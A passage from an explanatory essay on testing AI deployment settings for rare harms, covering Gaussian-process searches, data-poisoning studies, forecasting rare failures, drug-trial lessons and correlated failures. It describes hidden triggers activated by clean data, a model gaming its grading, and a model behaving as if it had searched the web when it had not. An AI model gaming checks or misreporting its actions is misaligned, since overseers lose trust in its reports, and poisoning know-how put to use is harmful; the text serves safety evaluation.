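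The share of replies with the trait mostly followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. An exact logistic curve is a straight line in log odds, so a GP on the log odds should fit it well. A GP fitted to the raw rates could extrapolate from the flat beginning and wrongly predict that stronger steering is safe. The share occasionally departed from the S-shape, for example where strong steering made the model produce mostly punctuation.

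Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that the damage steering does to general predictions grows with the square of the steering strength when that strength is small, so doubling it does about four times the damage. In experiments on real models, the damage followed the same U-shape around zero but levelled off at high strengths.

These results concern the trait the team is steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one often changed many others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work reporting that some traits move in the opposite direction to the one intended. A smooth curve for the intended behaviour is therefore not evidence that other harms change smoothly or rise as steering gets stronger.

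### When dilution makes the harm worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest counterexample to "less is safer". The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for a user called Michael. After training on these lists, a copy of the original model never answered ordinary questions in German.

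The team then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Adding this harmless data activated a hidden trigger in the original 5,000 lists.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none of the lists came from the German-speaking model, peaked at 58.7% when 30% did, and fell back to zero when all of them did. Extra training steps did not explain the effect. The effect disappeared when the team removed the names from the prompts.

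The same thing happened with more harmful behaviour and without number lists.

| Experiment | Trained on poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists: answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated bird names: writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks: misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier: misreads marked digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

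The third row matters most for safety. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the grading of its work, under a system prompt that asked it to do so. Each training set had 970 examples, so the set with 20% poisoned data contained 194 bad ones. The model trained on it still gave more than twice as many misaligned answers under that prompt as the model trained on 970 bad examples. Under a normal assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training.

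Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the behaviour to either. It mostly attributes it to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that explanation and leave the trigger. If *n*_p is the number of poisoned examples and *n*_c the number of clean ones, the strength of the behaviour when the trigger is present is

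*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c))

Here *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a perfect match, and *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behaviour to the task and the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), the strength is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 matching clean examples are added.

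Unrelated clean data had much less effect. General instructions produced no German answers, and maths problems left the misalignment rate at 6.0%. The experiments are also limited because the language models were small and the team built the poisoned data deliberately. With enough poisoned data, one of the two language models learned to give German answers without any clean examples.

Dilution can still reduce harm in ordinary use. In *ContextLift* (2026), 34–38% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned after training without any protection, compared with 1.7–2.4% in a diluted setting. Mentioning the subject of the bad examples raised the diluted rate to 11.5–22.0%. Training may be unsafe even with no bad examples. The training examples in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) were all appropriate in their own context, yet misalignment on gender-equality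 questions rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

### What a GP search would have done

Suppose a team searches over the share of poisoned lists, from 0 to 1, and finds no harm at either end. The harm score, prior and noise level are those of the earlier worked example, where the limit is 0, and both tests score −1. With a length-scale equal to the whole range, the excess probability at a share of 0.3, the most harmful mixture in the experiment, is 1%, so the search would allow that mixture at almost any tolerance. With a length-scale of a quarter of the range, the probability would be 33%, and the search would reject the mixture at a tolerance of 0.25.

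A model that constrains harm to rise with the share would do worse, because the clean result at 100% would then imply that every lower share is safe.

Trying the mixture might not reveal the mistake, because the model produces no German when the prompt lacks the name Michael. If the tests missed it, the search would record another clean result and its uncertainty would fall. The team therefore needs tests that include features of the training data, such as its names, formats and subjects. Since nobody knows every possible trigger, the team should also remove or standardise features that identify where data came from. Clarke and colleagues suggest this precaution but have not tested it.

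If the tests can detect the harm, comparing predictions with results will show that the curve is wrong. At a share of 0.3, the GP predicts a score of −0.94, and a new noisy result should fall within about 0.64 of that two times in three. A score of +1 would be three standard deviations too high. The team should write down each prediction before the trial and stop the search if a result misses by that much, because refitting the same GP would leave the wrong assumption in place.

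The team should first run this check in a sandbox and include the middle of the range. It should train each candidate mixture in full, since testing the parts separately would have missed the effect. Repeated training runs show whether the onset moves, and separate results for each type of question show whether an average hides a jump. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with the same rate on a standard test can misbehave in different ways, so one overall rate can also hide a change from mild harms to severe ones.

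### Harms too rare to count

With a uniform prior and a tolerance of 0.25, cutting a low harm limit tenfold raises the number of clean trials required about tenfold.

| Harm limit | Clean trials required |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 1% | 137 |
| 0.1% | 1,385 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 138,600 |

A cancer trial can work with three or six patients because it accepts a high rate of harm. Even at a limit of 1 harm in 100,000 sessions, an AI service with a million sessions a day would harm ten people daily. If a cohort of 150 sessions, as in the travel company's search, showed no harm, the probability that the true rate exceeds this limit would still be 99.8%. A setting with a harm rate a hundred times the limit would produce such a cohort 86% of the time.

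The larger service could collect 138,600 sessions in a few hours, but someone has to check them, which would take 2,310 hours at one minute each. If a single harm occurs, the requirement rises to about 269,000 sessions. A tolerance of 0.25 is also hard to defend for a severe harm, and a tolerance of 0.01 would require about 460,500 sessions without a harm.

The team could start with a prior under which harm is rare. A beta prior with parameters 1 and 100,000 has a mean of about 1 in 100,000 and reduces the requirement to 38,600 clean sessions. But this prior is equivalent to 99,999 clean sessions that the team never ran, so it affects the decision far more than the evidence does.

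### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test is more informative if it measures how close each request came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with elicitation probabilities, which here are the chances that each request gets a harmful reply. A request that gets a safe reply once may still get a harmful one in 1% of repeated attempts, and the most dangerous requests account for much of the risk.

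The method estimates the elicitation probability of each test request, takes the ten highest and extrapolates from them to a larger number of requests. It assumes that −log *p*, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst request, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −log *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the probability will be 4.6% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

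In tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the average error was about fifty-fold, so some forecasts must have missed badly. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The method also assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones.

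In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, replaced its last reply with one from the model awaiting release, and counted misbehaviour. No user saw the new replies, so a team could use the same method to compare settings before a live search.

Across three releases and 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later seen in use. They predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a model that used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large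 errors to differences between the simulation and the live system.

Simulations are still likely to miss very rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain a disaster that happens once in 10 million. If such events are independent, the chance of seeing none is about 90%.

Testers can get more information from each test by concentrating on requests that are likely to fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this on variations of school maths problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, named after a success rate of 99.999%. Their method learns which variations cause errors, tests those more often, and corrects for the uneven sampling. If a type of request makes up 1% of real use but 50% of the test, each failure on it counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Random testing needed up to 156 times as many runs to reach the same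 precision. However, the method has to find some failures before it can learn where they occur, and Kim, Gu and colleagues left out models and problems with too few failures to measure.

### Near misses as a substitute signal

When severe harm is too rare to observe, milder versions of it may be common enough to model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimated the probability of extremely long replies by raising a length threshold in stages. Suppose a tenth of prompts produce more than 500 words. The method generates variations of those prompts, and a tenth of the variations produce more than 2,000 words. It then generates variations of that tenth, and a fifth of the new set produce more than 8,000 words. The estimated probability of a reply over 8,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%.

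As few as 200 tests were enough to estimate such probabilities. However, the prompts were artificial strings of words, so Eshra and colleagues caution that their figures are not rates for real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the severe event. Reply length is such a score, but a system either leaks a password or does not, so there may be no gradual rise to measure before a leak.

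The travel company could count overpayments above £10, £100 and £1,000, including those that a check blocked before any money moved. These counts would help to forecast a £10,000 overpayment if the same error caused overpayments of every size. They would be of little use for forecasting losses to a criminal who found a way to redirect refunds.

A model's internal activity may provide another early signal. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a pattern of internal activity associated with morally dubious characters. The pattern became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. A team could stop raising the share of bad examples once this activity increased. But the researchers found the pattern by studying models that were already misaligned, and an unfamiliar kind of harm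 might not activate it.

### Two drug trials that gave no warning

In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The dose was one five-hundredth of an amount that monkeys had tolerated. Within hours, all six had a severe immune reaction and their organs began to fail. They survived with intensive care.

No dose–response model could have prevented this, because there were no human results to fit and the evidence for the first dose came from animals that did not react as people do.

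The volunteers received the drug one after another within a short time, so the first reaction came too late to protect the rest. European guidance has since called for giving a new drug to one person first and waiting before treating the others in the cohort. Waiting could have limited the injuries to one person, though it cannot make the first dose safer.

The second trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug intended for pain and anxiety, in January 2016. *Elevated Brain Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase Induces Depressive-Like Phenotypes in Rodent Models* reports that one participant died and five went to hospital. Earlier groups had taken lower daily doses without serious harm. The first volunteer fell ill on the fifth day of repeated dosing, when the whole group had already taken several doses. Treating one person first would have helped only if the doctors had waited until the fifth day to treat the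 others.

Results from similar drugs were also misleading. The drug blocked an enzyme that breaks down a natural cannabis-like substance, and hundreds of people had taken other drugs that blocked the same enzyme without any such reaction. According to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, American and European regulators concluded that this drug had done the damage by acting on something other than that enzyme. A GP that also used data from the similar drugs would have made equally wrong predictions with less uncertainty.

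Animal studies had found some warning signs. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports that animals died as researchers raised the dose, and that they became weak and lost coordination even below toxic doses. But a high enough dose of almost any drug harms animals, so these results did not show which human dose would be dangerous.

An AI team can easily copy the one-person-first rule. Instead of sending a new setting to 150 users at once, it can start with one session, then run ten, waiting for the results of each step before continuing. If the setting harms everyone, one person is hurt instead of 150. The rule offers little protection against rarer harms. At a harm rate of 1%, the first ten sessions would all pass without harm about 90% of the time.

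### One model, many users at once

Unlike patients on the same dose, who have different bodies, users of an AI system share the same model, so a single fault can hurt all of them on the same day.

Suppose that on 1% of days an airline changes its website and the travel assistant mishandles every booking. The service handles 10,000 bookings a day, and the first day is clean. If the company treats the bookings as independent, the excess probability for a 1% limit is practically zero. But a website change affects every booking that day, so the company has only one independent observation. The correct excess probability is 0.99², or 98%, and more bookings on the same day would not lower it. The company would need 137 clean days to meet a tolerance of 0.25.

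Errors can also cluster on certain requests. Kim and colleagues found that one number in a maths problem accounted for 82% of one model's failures. Asking the model many times and taking the majority answer removed random mistakes but not these clustered ones, so a second copy of the same model would be a poor safety check.

A low average can hide serious harm to one group. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and never to someone bored on a road trip. If one user in 1,000 asked about fishing and no one else got misaligned answers, the average rate of misaligned answers would be 0.0087%. That would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but the rate for users who asked about fishing would be 870 times the limit.

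Harm is also harder to repair when it affects many people at once. If staff can correct 20 wrong bookings a day and a new setting causes 10,000 at once, some customers' flights may leave before staff reach them. The team should limit how many people use a new setting at once to the number it could help if all of them were harmed.

### Systems and users that change during the search

The search also relies on earlier results still describing the system. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more during the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and its successor. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this, but the changes would affect a search whatever their cause.

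Users also change over time, finding new uses for a system, connecting it to new tools and checking its work less as they come to trust it. Williams and colleagues' forecasts had an average error of 2.44-fold when based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold when based on recent ones. The older conversations also came from a different group of users, so their age may not explain the whole difference.

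A GP can allow for change by treating time as another input, so that old results gradually lose their influence. In the earlier worked example, one score of −1 at a setting gives it an excess probability of 4%. Suppose the correlation between harm now and harm later halves every month. Without new results, the excess probability at that setting passes a tolerance of 25% after about 17 days and reaches 33% after a month. Once it passes the tolerance, the team would have to test the setting again before using it.

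The same calculation applies to the safe starting configuration, which may no longer be safe to return to if the search spends two months elsewhere. Some users should therefore stay on it throughout. Their results show whether harm is rising because of the new setting or because something else has changed.
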